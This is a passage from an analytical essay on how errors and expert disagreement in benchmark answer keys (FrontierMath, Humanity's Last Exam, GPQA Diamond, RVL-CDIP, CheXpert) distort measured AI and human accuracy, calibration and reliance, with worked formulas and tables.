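Undetected errors may also have made the problems look harder than they were. In October 2025 Epoch pooled 127 runs of various AI models on FrontierMath's three lower tiers and found that no model had solved 125 of the 290 problems (43 percent) in any run. It guessed that about 30 percent of the problems would stay unsolved however often the models tried, and attributed a third of those to errors and the rest to difficulty. The later audit found faults in 43 percent of the problems in these tiers. These may not be the same problems that went unsolved, and a problem with faulty wording may still be solvable, but Epoch almost certainly attributed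 to difficulty some failures that were due to errors in the answer key.

The corrected version is probably much better. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched the revised key on 87 percent of the problems in the lower tiers and 88 percent in the highest. Because the answers are so hard to guess, a match is good evidence that the key is right, unless the AI and the key share an error, which is possible because AI systems took part in the audit. If there are no shared errors, at most about 13 percent of the answers in the revised key are wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) listed no further corrections by mid-November.

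### Do harder problems have more errors?

If mistakes build up over the steps of a solution, harder problems should have more of them. FrontierMath allows a direct test because Epoch sorted its problems by difficulty before the audit. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 |
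| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% |

The share of faulty problems was 5 points lower in Tier 4, the hardest tier. Tier 4 has only 50 problems, so the gap could easily be due to chance and doesn't show that research-level problems are more reliable. But the figures also don't support the idea that errors increase with difficulty.

That idea could still be right, because the table can't rule out at least two explanations for its results. Tier 4's writers and reviewers may have taken more care, which would offset the greater risk of a mistake. Or the audit may have missed more errors in Tier 4, since the problems that are hardest to write are also the hardest to check.

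Difficulty does affect how often a faulty problem is removed. Epoch removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 but only 5 of the 128 in the lower tiers. The numbers are small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. A mathematician who finds an error in an undergraduate problem can usually work out the right answer and correct the key. In a research-level problem, the error may have hidden that nobody knows how to solve it.

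### Five minutes for each question

HLE's reviewers had less time than FrontierMath's. Phan and colleagues didn't require them to do the most important check, verifying the full accuracy of a rationale, if it would take more than five minutes. The reviewers rated each question's difficulty and fit to its subject, and the best questions were selected in a second round. After the release, the organisers offered rewards for reporting errors.

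The rule exempted the questions that most needed checking, because an expert can confirm few answers within five minutes on questions meant to defeat the best AI systems. A question could therefore pass because it looked difficult and well made, even if nobody other than its writer had worked out the answer. This would help explain the high share of bad rationales in HLE-Verified, many of which would have failed if a reviewer had followed the argument to the end.

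Checking an answer properly can take a lot of work. One of FutureHouse's examples is a question about how long a single-dose ampule, a small sealed container of medicine, stays usable after being punctured in a sterile environment. The keyed answer was one hour, based on United States Pharmacopeia standards. FutureHouse read the relevant chapter and concluded that the one-hour limit applies to single-dose vials, and that the contents of an ampule must be used immediately. An independent expert agreed. To notice the error, a reviewer had to find the right chapter and see which containers the limit covered.

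FutureHouse also found a probable source for this mistake, an easily misread presentation slide on a pharmacy regulator's website. AI research tools often give the same one-hour answer after finding the slide. An AI that shares the key's error in this way can score a point for a wrong answer.

Another question asked what adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, had been recorded eating. The keyed answer was nectar. FutureHouse searched the literature and found reports of nectar feeding in related insects but none in snakeflies. A study of stomach contents had found aphids and occasionally pollen. The evidence against the keyed answer is weaker here than in the ampule case. The question's rationale mentions several papers that report nectar feeding, and FutureHouse concedes that a record may exist somewhere a search wouldn't reach. The 29 percent error rate therefore includes answers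 that lack support but haven't been proven false.

### Questions written to defeat an AI

FutureHouse considers the way HLE collected its questions the most important cause of the errors, and a stricter review would not have removed it. Writers had to submit each question to leading AI models, and it went to human reviewers only if the models failed to give the keyed answer. FutureHouse believes this encouraged trick questions, some so contrived that the writers and reviewers lost track of what the questions meant.

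FutureHouse's best example is a question that asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. Most chemists would probably say radon, the rarest found in nature. The keyed answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objects that oganesson is predicted to be a solid, that some chemists think it is too reactive to count as noble, and that published lists of the Earth's noble gases, including one from 2002, leave it out. The keyed answer depends on a particular reading of both "noble gas" and "terrestrial matter". The question was accepted because an AI that gave the sensible answer was marked wrong.

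The filter would have raised the error rate even without any trick questions. An AI's answer can differ from the key because the AI is wrong or because the key is wrong. A filter based only on disagreement keeps both kinds of question, but it discards most sound questions because the AI gets them right.

Suppose writers submit 10,000 questions and 5 percent of the keyed answers are wrong. An AI gets 80 percent of the correctly keyed questions right, and for simplicity, its answer never matches a wrong key. The AI gets 1,900 of the 9,500 correctly keyed questions wrong, and these pass the filter. All 500 questions with a wrong key pass as well. The finished test has 2,400 questions, so filtering alone has raised the share with a wrong key from 5 percent to 21 percent.

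In general, let *e* be the share of wrong keys among the submitted questions and *a* the AI's true accuracy, the share of its answers that are in fact right. Then

share of wrong keys after filtering = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

The result depends heavily on how good the AI is.

| AI's true accuracy (a) | Sound questions kept | Wrongly keyed questions kept | Share of wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
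| 20% | 7,600 | 500 | 6% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 500 | 10% |
| 80% | 1,900 | 500 | 21% |
| 95% | 475 | 500 | 51% |
| 99% | 95 | 500 | 84% |

An AI filter that keeps only the questions the AI gets wrong does little harm when the AI is weak, because it gets most questions wrong anyway. GPQA Diamond's filter, which kept questions that most non-experts got wrong, also does little harm, because non-experts failed most of GPQA's questions. But when the AI is right 95 percent of the time, more than half of the remaining questions have a wrong answer key. A team that uses the AI filter with better and better models will get a worse test each time, unless its writers make fewer mistakes or its reviewers catch more.

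The simplifying assumption makes little difference if the AI's errors are independent of the writers'. On four-option questions, an AI that is wrong 20 percent of the time will sometimes pick the writer's wrong option by chance, and the filter will discard those questions. This lowers the share of wrong keys from 21 to 20 percent. The share falls further, to 12 percent, if the AI repeats the writer's mistake on half of the wrongly keyed questions, because the filter then discards 250 of them. Even 12 percent is more than twice the rate among the submitted questions, and the errors the filter removes are the ones the AI would have reproduced.

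HLE's records suggest how strong the effect may have been. Phan and colleagues logged about 70,000 attempts to submit a question, of which about 13,000 got past the AI models. If 5 percent of the attempts had a wrong key and all of these passed, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000, or 27 percent. A share of 18 percent would require wrong keys in only 3.3 percent of the attempts.

Those figures are only a rough guide. Human reviewers then chose among the 13,000 questions and presumably rejected some of those with wrong answers, so the original error rate may have been higher than 3.3 percent. Many of the 70,000 attempts may also have been new versions of a question that the AI had already answered. A writer who keeps rewording a question until every model fails may make it harder or may make its keyed answer wrong, and the question passes the filter in both cases.

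## How does a faulty key limit the accuracy a study can measure?

When the answer key is wrong on a question, a participant who answers correctly loses the point, and one who makes the same mistake as the question writer gains it. A participant's scored accuracy, the share of answers that match the key, can therefore differ from their true accuracy, the share that are correct. A short formula relates scored accuracy to true accuracy if participants' mistakes are independent of the mistakes in the key.

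### From true accuracy to scored accuracy

The formula is the earlier one for a validator's agreement with the key, with the participant in the validator's place. Let *a* be the participant's true accuracy. As before, *e* is the share of wrong keyed answers and *q* is the matching chance. Scored accuracy is then

s = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)eq

The first term covers questions that the participant and the key both get right, and the second covers questions on which both make the same mistake. The formula assumes that every question has one right answer, so it doesn't apply to contested questions, even if a majority vote decided the keyed answer.

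A participant who is always right (a = 1) scores 1 − e, which is 90 percent if 10 percent of the keyed answers are wrong. A participant who guesses at random on four-option questions has a true accuracy of 25 percent and still scores 25 percent (22.5 points from correctly keyed questions and 2.5 from miskeyed ones). More accurate participants therefore lose more points to a faulty key.

Collecting the terms in *a* shows what happens to comparisons:

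s = eq + a(1 − e − eq)

The first term is the same for everyone, so the measured gap between two people is their true gap multiplied by (1 − e − eq). If 10 percent of the key is wrong and each question has four equally tempting options, q is 1/3 and the factor is 0.87. With two options, as in Recchia and colleagues' experiment, two wrong answers always match, so q is 1 and the factor falls to 0.8. For open-ended questions where nobody would match the key's wrong answer by chance, q is 0 and the factor is 0.9.

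Suppose people answer 60 percent of four-option questions correctly on their own and 75 percent with an AI's help. If the key is wrong on 10 percent of the questions, they score 55.3 and 68.3 percent, so the true gain of 15 points appears as 13. The smaller gain is also harder to detect. If each participant answers one question, a study needs 150 people in each group with a perfect key, and 216 with the faulty one, for an 80 percent chance of finding the gain at the usual 5 percent significance level.

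| Wrong keys (e) | Score of a perfect answerer | Measured gain | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 15 points | 150 |
| 5% | 95% | 14 points | 180 |
| 10% | 90% | 13 points | 216 |
| 20% | 80% | 11 points | 316 |
| 30% | 70% | 9 points | 481 |

The number of people a study needs rises faster than the measured gain falls, because that number is inversely proportional to the square of the gain. Recruiting more people makes the gain easier to detect but doesn't restore the points lost to the faulty key.

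Adding participants also can't make up for an unlucky choice of questions. If a researcher draws 20 questions from a source where 10 percent of the keys are wrong, she will get two faulty ones on average, but she has a 12 percent chance of getting none and a 13 percent chance of getting four or more. Everyone in the study faces the same faulty questions, so only a larger set of questions would reduce this variation.

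*Lie to Me* (2026), which tested 12 AI models on 498 questions including all of GPQA Diamond, argues that label errors don't affect comparisons between models because every model faces the same ones. If errors are independent, they preserve the models' ranking but change the gaps between their scores. The study's main measure is whether a model gives an honest explanation after a hint has changed its answer. This measure is less vulnerable to label errors because researchers can judge it without a key.

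### Expert agreement as a ceiling

Rein, GPQA's lead author, thinks people are too quick to dismiss a test because it contains mistakes. He proposes using the rate at which experts agree with the key as a ceiling, which would be 74 percent for the full GPQA set. He would not read much into differences between models above that ceiling, but he argues that results below it are valid despite the test's mistakes.

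The agreement rate can set the ceiling much too low because validators also make mistakes. In the earlier example with 10 percent of the keys wrong, validators agree with the key on 74 percent of the questions, but a perfect answerer would score 90 percent. A model could exceed Rein's ceiling by 16 points by knowing more than the validators. His account also understates how much a faulty key distorts scores below the ceiling. Two models stay in the same order there, but the faulty key shrinks the gap between them by the same factor whether they score around 40 percent or 80 percent.

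Rechecking a sample of the labels gives a better estimate of the ceiling. *TamilEOT* (2026) is a collection of Tamil telephone speech for training software to recognise when a speaker has finished. A listener rechecked 197 clips, which led to an estimate that 97.1 percent of the labels are right. A score much higher than that "would mean agreeing with labeller error". The best model scores 86.13 percent, so the ceiling doesn't limit it yet. The estimate is rough because it depends on one listener, who was wrong about three of the clips.

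The distance from the ceiling also affects what a lost point means. A share *ae* of all answers are right but lose the point because the key is wrong, so the share of lost points that are the key's fault is

ae / (1 − s)

If 10 percent of the key is wrong and each question has four options, the share of answers marked wrong that are actually correct is 13 percent for a participant whose true accuracy is 60 percent, 48 percent at 90 percent, and 91 percent at 99 percent. The answers marked wrong are therefore mostly real mistakes for a weak participant but mostly errors in the key for a very strong one.

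Measurements on AI systems fit this pattern. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) describes a model that matched the labels on about 87 percent of 1,065 test items. A second AI labelled the same items and disagreed with 37 of the labels, but only 11 percent of the model's mistakes were on those items. Label errors account for a far larger share of the questions that strong systems all get wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 image classifiers on the 50,000 validation photographs in ImageNet, which people have since relabelled. The original label was wrong for 11.1 percent of all photographs but for 61 percent of those that every classifier missed. Another 26 percent of the missed photographs had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 11 percent had a correct label and a single object.

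### When an AI makes the same mistakes as the key

Rein qualifies his proposal by noting that a model might score above the ceiling because it has learned to predict question writers' mistakes. He finds this ability interesting, but it isn't the ability to answer science questions.

Under the formula, nobody can expect to score more than 1 − e as long as most of the key is right. A score clearly above that is evidence of shared errors.

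The effect of shared errors has a simple form. On correctly keyed questions, the score is accurate. On the wrongly keyed ones, let *r* be the share the model answers correctly and *m* the share on which it gives the keyed wrong answer. Then

s − a = e(m − r)

The model's scored accuracy is higher than its true accuracy if, in the cases where the key is wrong, the model gives the key's answer more often than the correct one. This equation doesn't assume that errors are independent.

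*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) examines the labels in RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages released through lawsuits against tobacco companies. Software has to sort the pages into 16 types, such as letters, memos and invoices. Seven undergraduates spent about two years checking every page against written criteria and found that about 10.5 percent of the labels were faulty, including those on pages that fitted none of the types or more than one. If these faults were independent of a model's answers, a perfect model would score about 90 percent, but the published record is 98.8 percent.

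Most of the top models had trained on pages with the same kinds of faulty labels. On the 1,166 test pages that received a new label, LayoutLMv3, a leading model, gave the old, wrong label 75.8 percent of the time and the right one 15.7 percent. These pages make up 3.2 percent of the corrected test, so scoring them by the old labels would raise the model's accuracy by 0.032 × (75.8 − 15.7), or about 1.9 percentage points.

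Some of the faulty labels would be hard to predict from the documents. Lawyers had stamped identification numbers on most of the pages, and pages with nearby numbers tended to have the same label. A classifier given only information about the stamps matched the original labels 69 percent of the time. When Larson and Leach erased the stamps, image models lost 12 to 18 points of accuracy on the pages that had no single clear type, but only 2 to 4 points on the others. The models had been using the stamps largely to reproduce labels that the pages didn't support.

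If models' errors were independent of the key's, correcting the key would raise every model's score, as the repairs to HLE did. When the RVL-CDIP key was corrected, models that had never trained on the collection gained 3 to 6 points, but the two top scorers, Donut and LayoutLMv3, lost 0.3 and 0.2 points. A much simpler classifier went from 1.7 points behind LayoutLMv3 to 0.2 points ahead. Part of each change came from removing pages that had no usable label, but the same pages were removed for every model.

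So even the order of two models can depend on errors in the key, contrary to the argument in *Lie to Me*. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) makes a narrower version of that argument. It accepts that label errors can change rankings if stronger models have learned a labeller's systematic errors from training data, but argues that its own models could not have learned them.

Shared errors can also exaggerate the measured benefit of AI assistance. In the earlier example, 10 percent of the key is wrong and people working alone are right 60 percent of the time. Suppose that with the AI's help they get 75 percent of the correctly keyed questions right. On the wrongly keyed questions, the AI tends to repeat the key's mistake, so they give the keyed wrong answer 65 percent of the time and the right answer only 25 percent of the time. Their true accuracy is then 70 percent, but their score is 74 percent. The study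 measures a gain of almost 19 points, when the true gain is 10. A researcher therefore can't assume that a faulty key will only make her underestimate the benefit.

### What does 96 percent on GPQA Diamond mean?

The best AI systems now score far above 74 percent on GPQA Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3 percent. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated", and Vals AI no longer runs it on new models.

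The simplest explanation is that few of Diamond's keys are wrong. If errors are independent, a score of 96.3 percent means at most 3.7 percent of the keyed answers, or about 7 of the 198, are wrong. The number is lower if the model made real mistakes.

Alternatively, the models may repeat the key's errors. If validators shared half of the writers' misconceptions, as in the earlier calculation, Diamond could contain about 14 wrong keys. A model that answered the other 184 questions correctly would need to give the keyed wrong answer to about 7 of the 14 to score 96.3 percent. That is plausible for a model that has learned from the same textbooks as the writers, and LayoutLMv3 repeated about three quarters of the wrong labels on its relabelled pages.

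The answers may also have leaked into the models' training data. A model that had memorised the key would reproduce the wrong entries as well as the right ones, so its score would be very weak evidence of the model's knowledge or the key's quality.

If models from different companies miss the same few questions and choose the same alternative, the keys to those questions are suspect, whereas scattered misses look more like ordinary mistakes. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* found only two Diamond questions on which all seven of its models agreed on an option other than the keyed one. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* flagged six, on which weaker models seemed to answer almost at random while stronger ones converged on another option. A wrong key would produce that pattern, but so would a wrong option written to tempt people who know the subject. Together the two methods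 point to at most eight questions, close to the seven that the score allows.

Neither method can find an error in the key when the models' answers match it. To find such errors, experts would have to recheck some of the questions that the models apparently got right. If the key were wrong on 7 of the 191 matched questions, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them 89 percent of the time, although the experts would still have to recognise the error.

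If a model's answers did match errors in the key, the kind of error would help to separate a shared misconception from a leak. A model can arrive at a common misconception by itself, but it is unlikely to reproduce a copying error unless it has seen the key. Researchers could also commission new questions from the same writers under the same rules and keep them private. A model that had memorised the old answers would do worse on the new questions, while one that shared the writers' misconceptions would do about as well as before.

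*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* found that Skywork-Reward V2, a model trained to grade chatbot answers, agreed with 78 percent of the labels identified as wrong on tests of picking the best of several answers. Similar models agreed with 38 percent. The cause could be leaked test answers or training aimed too closely at that kind of test, but the responses alone aren't enough to tell which.

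For GPQA Diamond, a small number of wrong keys is the most likely explanation, since there are about as many suspect questions as questions the leading model missed. But this conclusion comes only from the missed questions, and rechecking those where the model's answer matched the key could overturn it. Until someone does that, small differences between the leading models mean little, because a lead of one percentage point is two questions, and a model could gain both by giving the same wrong answers as the key.

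### Why accurate confidence can look like overconfidence

Many studies ask participants how sure they are of their answers. People or models are well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right, for example if 80 percent of the answers they give with 80 percent confidence are right. A faulty key changes how often they appear to be right but not their stated confidence.

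For someone who is perfectly calibrated, confidence equals true accuracy, so the formula for scored accuracy applies at each level of confidence. With 10 percent of the key wrong and four options, the results are:

| Stated confidence | True accuracy | Scored accuracy | Apparent overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 55.3% | 4.7 points |
| 80% | 80% | 72.7% | 7.3 points |
| 95% | 95% | 85.7% | 9.3 points |
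| 100% | 100% | 90% | 10 points |

This person has judged her own knowledge perfectly but appears overconfident at every level, most of all where she knows the most. A study might wrongly conclude that she needs training to doubt herself more. Developers would make the same mistake if they lowered an AI model's stated confidence to fit the key.

Hanada and Futami point out that tests of calibration usually treat the labels as the truth. A researcher who knows the error rate can correct for it by solving the formula for true accuracy:

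a = (s − eq) / (1 − e − eq)

*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) takes this approach for AI classifiers. As in the table, it assumes that a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other options. It needs the average error rate among the answers at each confidence level, but not a list of which labels are wrong. Hanada and Futami correct for labellers who differ in how often they make each kind of mistake.

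The correction depends on assuming the right error rate for the key. In the 95 percent row, assuming that 10 percent of the key is wrong recovers the true accuracy of 95 percent. A researcher who assumed 5 percent would estimate 90 percent and still report 5 points of overconfidence that don't exist. If she assumed 15 percent, her estimate would be almost 101 percent, an impossible result that would at least alert her that something was wrong.

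A model's overconfidence can be hidden when it makes the same errors as the key. Suppose a model gives every answer with 95 percent confidence and matches the key 95 percent of the time, both where the key is right and where it is wrong. Scored against the key, the model looks perfectly calibrated. But if 10 percent of the key is wrong, the model is right on 95 percent of the correctly keyed questions and at most 5 percent of the others, so its true accuracy is at most 86 percent.

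## What if the experts disagree because no single answer is right?

The formulas for a faulty key assume that every question has one right answer. Some questions don't have one, or have one that nobody has established. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tutor's hint to a student. One expert teacher may call it good support while another says it gives away the answer, and both can defend their view. If a researcher uses the first teacher's verdict as the key, the key is one of several defensible opinions. A participant who agrees with the second teacher is then marked wrong without having made a mistake.

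Experts can also disagree about a plain fact when they have too little evidence. A patient either has pneumonia or doesn't, but a chest X-ray may not show which. A later test could prove one side wrong, whereas no test would settle the dispute about the hint. A researcher can't tell from the experts' answers alone which kind of contested item they have.

Some questions seem to have no single right answer only because they are unclear or leave out information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 29,511 cases in which two or more doctors judged whether an AI's reply to a health question met a given standard. The doctors disagreed in 22.5 percent of them. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Missing context explained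 only about 3 percent of the variation, so most of the disagreement remains unexplained. Still, a researcher whose experts disagree should first check whether the question left out something the experts needed.

A researcher can also ask the experts to explain their answers. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators gave reasons for their labels and later judged whether those reasons were valid. A label is probably a mistake if its own annotator no longer accepts it. If both sides still stand by their answers, the disagreement may be genuine.

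### How often an expert matches the majority

When experts disagree, researchers usually key the majority answer. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, use a simple model to show what this does to scores. Let *p* be the share of experts who give the majority answer to a question. Another expert with the same training will give that answer with probability *p*, like a biased coin landing heads. If *p* is the same for every question, then

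expected accuracy = p

An expert who takes a test on which her colleagues typically split 60–40 should therefore expect to score about 60 percent. The chance that she matches the key on at least *r* of *N* questions is

Pr(score ≥ r) = Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = r to k = N

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions out of *N*. With 100 questions and *p* at 0.6, her chance of scoring 80 or more is 0.000016. At 0.9, it is 0.99. She has the same knowledge in both cases, and only the level of agreement among her colleagues has changed.

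A person who guesses on two-option questions scores 50 percent on average, whatever the experts think. The expert's expected lead over the guesser is 40 percentage points when *p* is 0.9 and 10 points when *p* is 0.6. When *p* is 0.6, the guesser has about a 9 percent chance of equalling or beating the expert on 100 questions, and about a 41 percent chance on ten.

### Chest X-rays on which radiologists split

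Elangovan and colleagues tested the model on 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a collection from Stanford's hospital. Five radiologists had independently marked nine findings on each image as present or absent, and the majority vote on each finding became the answer key. The team scored three other radiologists and four AI systems against this key. The three radiologists' average accuracy was about 0.95 where all five agreed and 0.63 where the five split 3–2, close to the 0.6 that the model predicts for such splits.

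The gap between the radiologists and the AI models also shrank on the split images. These are the accuracy figures for Google's Gemini 3 on three of the findings:

| Finding | Radiologists, 3–2 split | Gemini 3, 3–2 split | Radiologists, all five agree | Gemini 3, all five agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices, such as tubes | 67% | 62% | 98% | 72% |
| Lung opacity | 62% | 59% | 96% | 89% |
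| Enlarged heart | 66% | 63% | 98% | 91% |

The effect is clearest for support devices. Gemini 3 was much worse than the radiologists at detecting them, but a researcher with just the split images would have seen a difference of only 5 points.

How far the gap closed depends on the measure. Elangovan and colleagues emphasise F1, which combines the share of an AI's positive calls that match the key with the share of the key's positives that the AI finds. The average F1 gap nearly vanished on split images, while the accuracy gap only narrowed. Averaged over all nine findings, Gemini 3's accuracy was 10 points below the radiologists' on unanimous images and 3 points below on split ones. On enlarged hearts, however, the accuracy gap for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was slightly larger on split images.

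Accuracy is the safer guide here because F1 can depend on so few images that a single miss changes it drastically. All five radiologists saw consolidation, a filling of the lung's air spaces, on only one X-ray, and pneumonia on only two.

Dermatologists' results follow the same pattern in one collection of cases but less clearly in another. Rikhye and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, counted an answer as right if its top three guesses included the condition in the answer key. In the first collection, dermatologists led the AI by 10 points on cases where a panel of three agreed unanimously, and trailed it by 1 point where all three panel members disagreed. In the second, their lead fell from 23 points to 11, so the AI still looked clearly worse.

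A weak system can therefore look expert if a test contains many contested items. Suppose an expert scores 95 percent on settled questions and 60 percent on split ones, while the AI scores 75 and 57. If one question in ten is split, the expert leads by 18 points. If nine in ten are split, she leads by less than 5, and a small study could easily miss the difference. The AI is equally skilled in both cases, but the second test has far fewer of the settled questions on which the expert does much better.

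This is one reason to report results separately by level of expert agreement. But that level is uncertain when the panel is small. If 80 percent of all radiologists would call a finding present, a panel of five will still split 3–2 about a quarter of the time.

### Is an adjudicator more than one more opinion?

In many medical studies, two doctors judge each case, and if they disagree, a third doctor's answer becomes the key. Elangovan and colleagues argue that researchers should treat this adjudicator as just another expert, because a different adjudicator might have chosen the other answer. If 60 percent of the field favours one of two answers, two adjudicators chosen at random would disagree 48 percent of the time.

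They apply this idea to about 200,000 screening mammograms, with a third opinion where the first two doctors disagreed. An AI system's accuracy was 42 points below the doctors' on images where the first two agreed and 25 points below where they didn't. This is weaker evidence than the chest X-ray test because no independent doctor took part. The team simulated one by picking at random from the labels used to make the answer key, so the simulated doctor was bound to score 100 percent on the images where the first two agreed.

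The argument works best against an adjudicator who decides alone. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (2018), specialists discussed each image and tried to reach a consensus, which the researchers treated as the best possible diagnosis. Discussion can bring out evidence that a vote misses. If one doctor points to a tiny bleed that the others overlooked and they all then see it, their new answer deserves more weight than another independent guess.

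But doctors can also reach a consensus because one of them is senior or stubborn. Thomas and colleagues warn that pressing people to agree can remove legitimate ambiguity from the data. It would help to give the same cases to a second group. If that group often reaches different answers, the first group's consensus is weak evidence that its answers are right.

### When the minority is right

The majority key has a more basic weakness on questions of fact, because a lone expert or an AI gets no credit for being right when most experts are wrong. If the majority is wrong on 20 of 100 questions, an expert who answers all 100 correctly scores 80, while one who always sides with the majority scores 100.

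Elangovan and colleagues limit their model to subjective questions, where the majority answer is the accepted standard. Their main test fits this limit poorly, because whether a patient has a chest tube is a matter of fact. The X-ray results still support the model's predictions of how often radiologists will agree with one another, but this doesn't show that those who disagreed with the majority were wrong.

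*p* also doesn't cap what an AI can score. On a question that splits experts 60–40, a system that always predicted the majority answer would score 100 percent. Elangovan and colleagues say that expected accuracy on such a question is 60 percent for people and machines alike, but this is true only if the machine's answers vary as an individual expert's do. On the 76 X-rays where the panel split over edema, or fluid in the lungs, Gemini 3 matched the majority 75 percent of the time, while the radiologists matched it 60 percent of the time. That could be luck, since Gemini was scored on nine findings and could have done well on one by chance. Even if it isn't, the score doesn't show whether Gemini read the images better or came closer to what most radiologists say.

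The majority diagnosis of a group of experts can match the recorded one barely more often than chance. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) collected 190 magnified images of skin lesions that all their AI models had misclassified and 80 that all had classified correctly. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, diagnosed the images without seeing the labels. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between the dermatologists' majority diagnosis and the recorded labels was 0.61 on the images the models had classified correctly and only 0.08 on those they had misclassified.

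Where a label is based on a biopsy, the dermatologists' majority was probably wrong, and a key based on that majority would have penalised any doctor who got the diagnosis right. But some labels may also be wrong. Cino and colleagues chose the difficult images because the models' answers differed from the labels, and selecting images this way picks up wrong labels along with hard cases, as happened in Humanity's Last Exam. Poor image quality also explains some of the failures. On images like these, two reasonable ways of making a key would give almost unrelated answers, so a finding about who relied on the AI too much could depend entirely on which key was used.

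### One answer, a spread of answers or none

A researcher can still choose to use a single answer. Doctors must decide whether to treat a patient even when their profession is divided, and the usual reliance scores require a right answer. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) recommends a single label for factual tasks, such as recording the status of a bill, where disagreement is mostly noise. For judgments of tone or offensiveness, it recommends keeping the disagreement, because the researcher wants to study the variation between people.

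Forcing an answer on a contested item makes the key depend on who happened to sit on the panel. If the field splits 60–40, a random panel of five will favor the minority answer 32 percent of the time, and even a panel of 25 will do so 15 percent of the time. Ties are worse because, as *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) points out, a model can be marked wrong for choosing an answer that as many listeners chose as the one in the key.

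The second option is to use the distribution of the experts' answers as the key. If six experts in ten choose A and four choose B, a participant could earn 0.6 points for A and 0.4 for B. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition for systems that learn from disagreement, instead scored systems on how well they predicted each annotator's answer. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) compares an AI's diagnoses with the range of expert opinions, because it found that experts often differ from one another more than AI models differ from the expert consensus.

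AI systems can learn to predict how annotators' answers are spread. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) trained models on the full set of annotators' answers and brought their predictions 32 percent closer to the annotators' distribution, on average, without loss of accuracy. This shows that the spread contains usable information, but not that the share of experts who give an answer to a question of fact is the right probability for that answer.

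Elangovan and colleagues object that scoring against the spread of expert answers doesn't solve their problem, since an expert can still do no better than chance when opinion is evenly divided. They don't prove this for this kind of scoring, but a calculation supports them when participants choose a single answer and earn credit equal to the share of experts who chose it. On a question that splits experts 60–40, a typical expert picks A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Her expected credit is 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52, while a guesser's is 0.50. Her lead is 2 percentage points, compared with 10 under a majority key.

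The spread of expert answers is more useful as a key if participants give probabilities, as they did in Recchia and colleagues' experiment. If the key gives A 60 percent, an expert who knows about the dispute might match it exactly, while someone who gives A 95 percent misses by 35 points. This scoring gives participants credit for knowing that the matter is unsettled, which a single-answer key can't do.

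The recorded split among experts also depends on how researchers collect their answers. Suppose ten experts all think that A and B are both reasonable, but have to pick one, and seven pick A. On another question, seven experts accept only A and three accept only B. The recorded result is 7–3 both times, although the first panel doesn't disagree at all. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, propose letting people mark every answer they find reasonable. They compared five commercial language models as judges of whether text was toxic. The usual method, which checks models against forced single answers, selected a judge that performed 34 percent worse than the one their method selected.

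Finally, a researcher can mark the item as undecided and leave it out of the main score. The auditors of Humanity's Last Exam did this with 689 items, and *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* left out borderline knee X-rays when it applied its new key. This avoids inventing a right answer, but it removes hard cases where people may most want advice. It also lets researchers drop inconvenient items, unless they set the rule for excluding items before they see the results.

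If ambiguous cases stay in the score, the rule for counting them can greatly change it. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a clinician reviewed labels that a panel of AI models had produced for matching patients to clinical trials. Agreement was 81.3 percent if each ambiguous case counted as half an agreement, and 96.9 percent if it counted as a full one. These figures imply that about 31 percent of the cases were ambiguous. Counting them all as disagreements would have lowered agreement to about 66 percent. The researchers rejected that method because the clinician had called the panel's reading defensible in each of those cases.

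The choice of answer key should depend on why the experts disagree. If a biopsy or some other test could settle the question, the item should stay undecided until the result is known, because a count of opinions is a poor substitute. If the question asks for a judgment that competent people make differently, the spread of expert answers is the better key. Imposing a single answer needs a justification from outside the panel, such as a rule that the participants were told to apply.

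### What over-reliance can mean without a right answer

When experts disagree about an item, nobody has established which advice is wrong, so a researcher has no basis for saying that people followed the AI too much.

A majority key hides this problem. Suppose specialists split 60–40, the AI recommends the less popular answer, and a participant accepts it. If the panel's majority matches the field's, the study counts her as over-reliant. But another randomly chosen panel of five would have a 32 percent chance of choosing her answer, and the same decision would then count as appropriate reliance.

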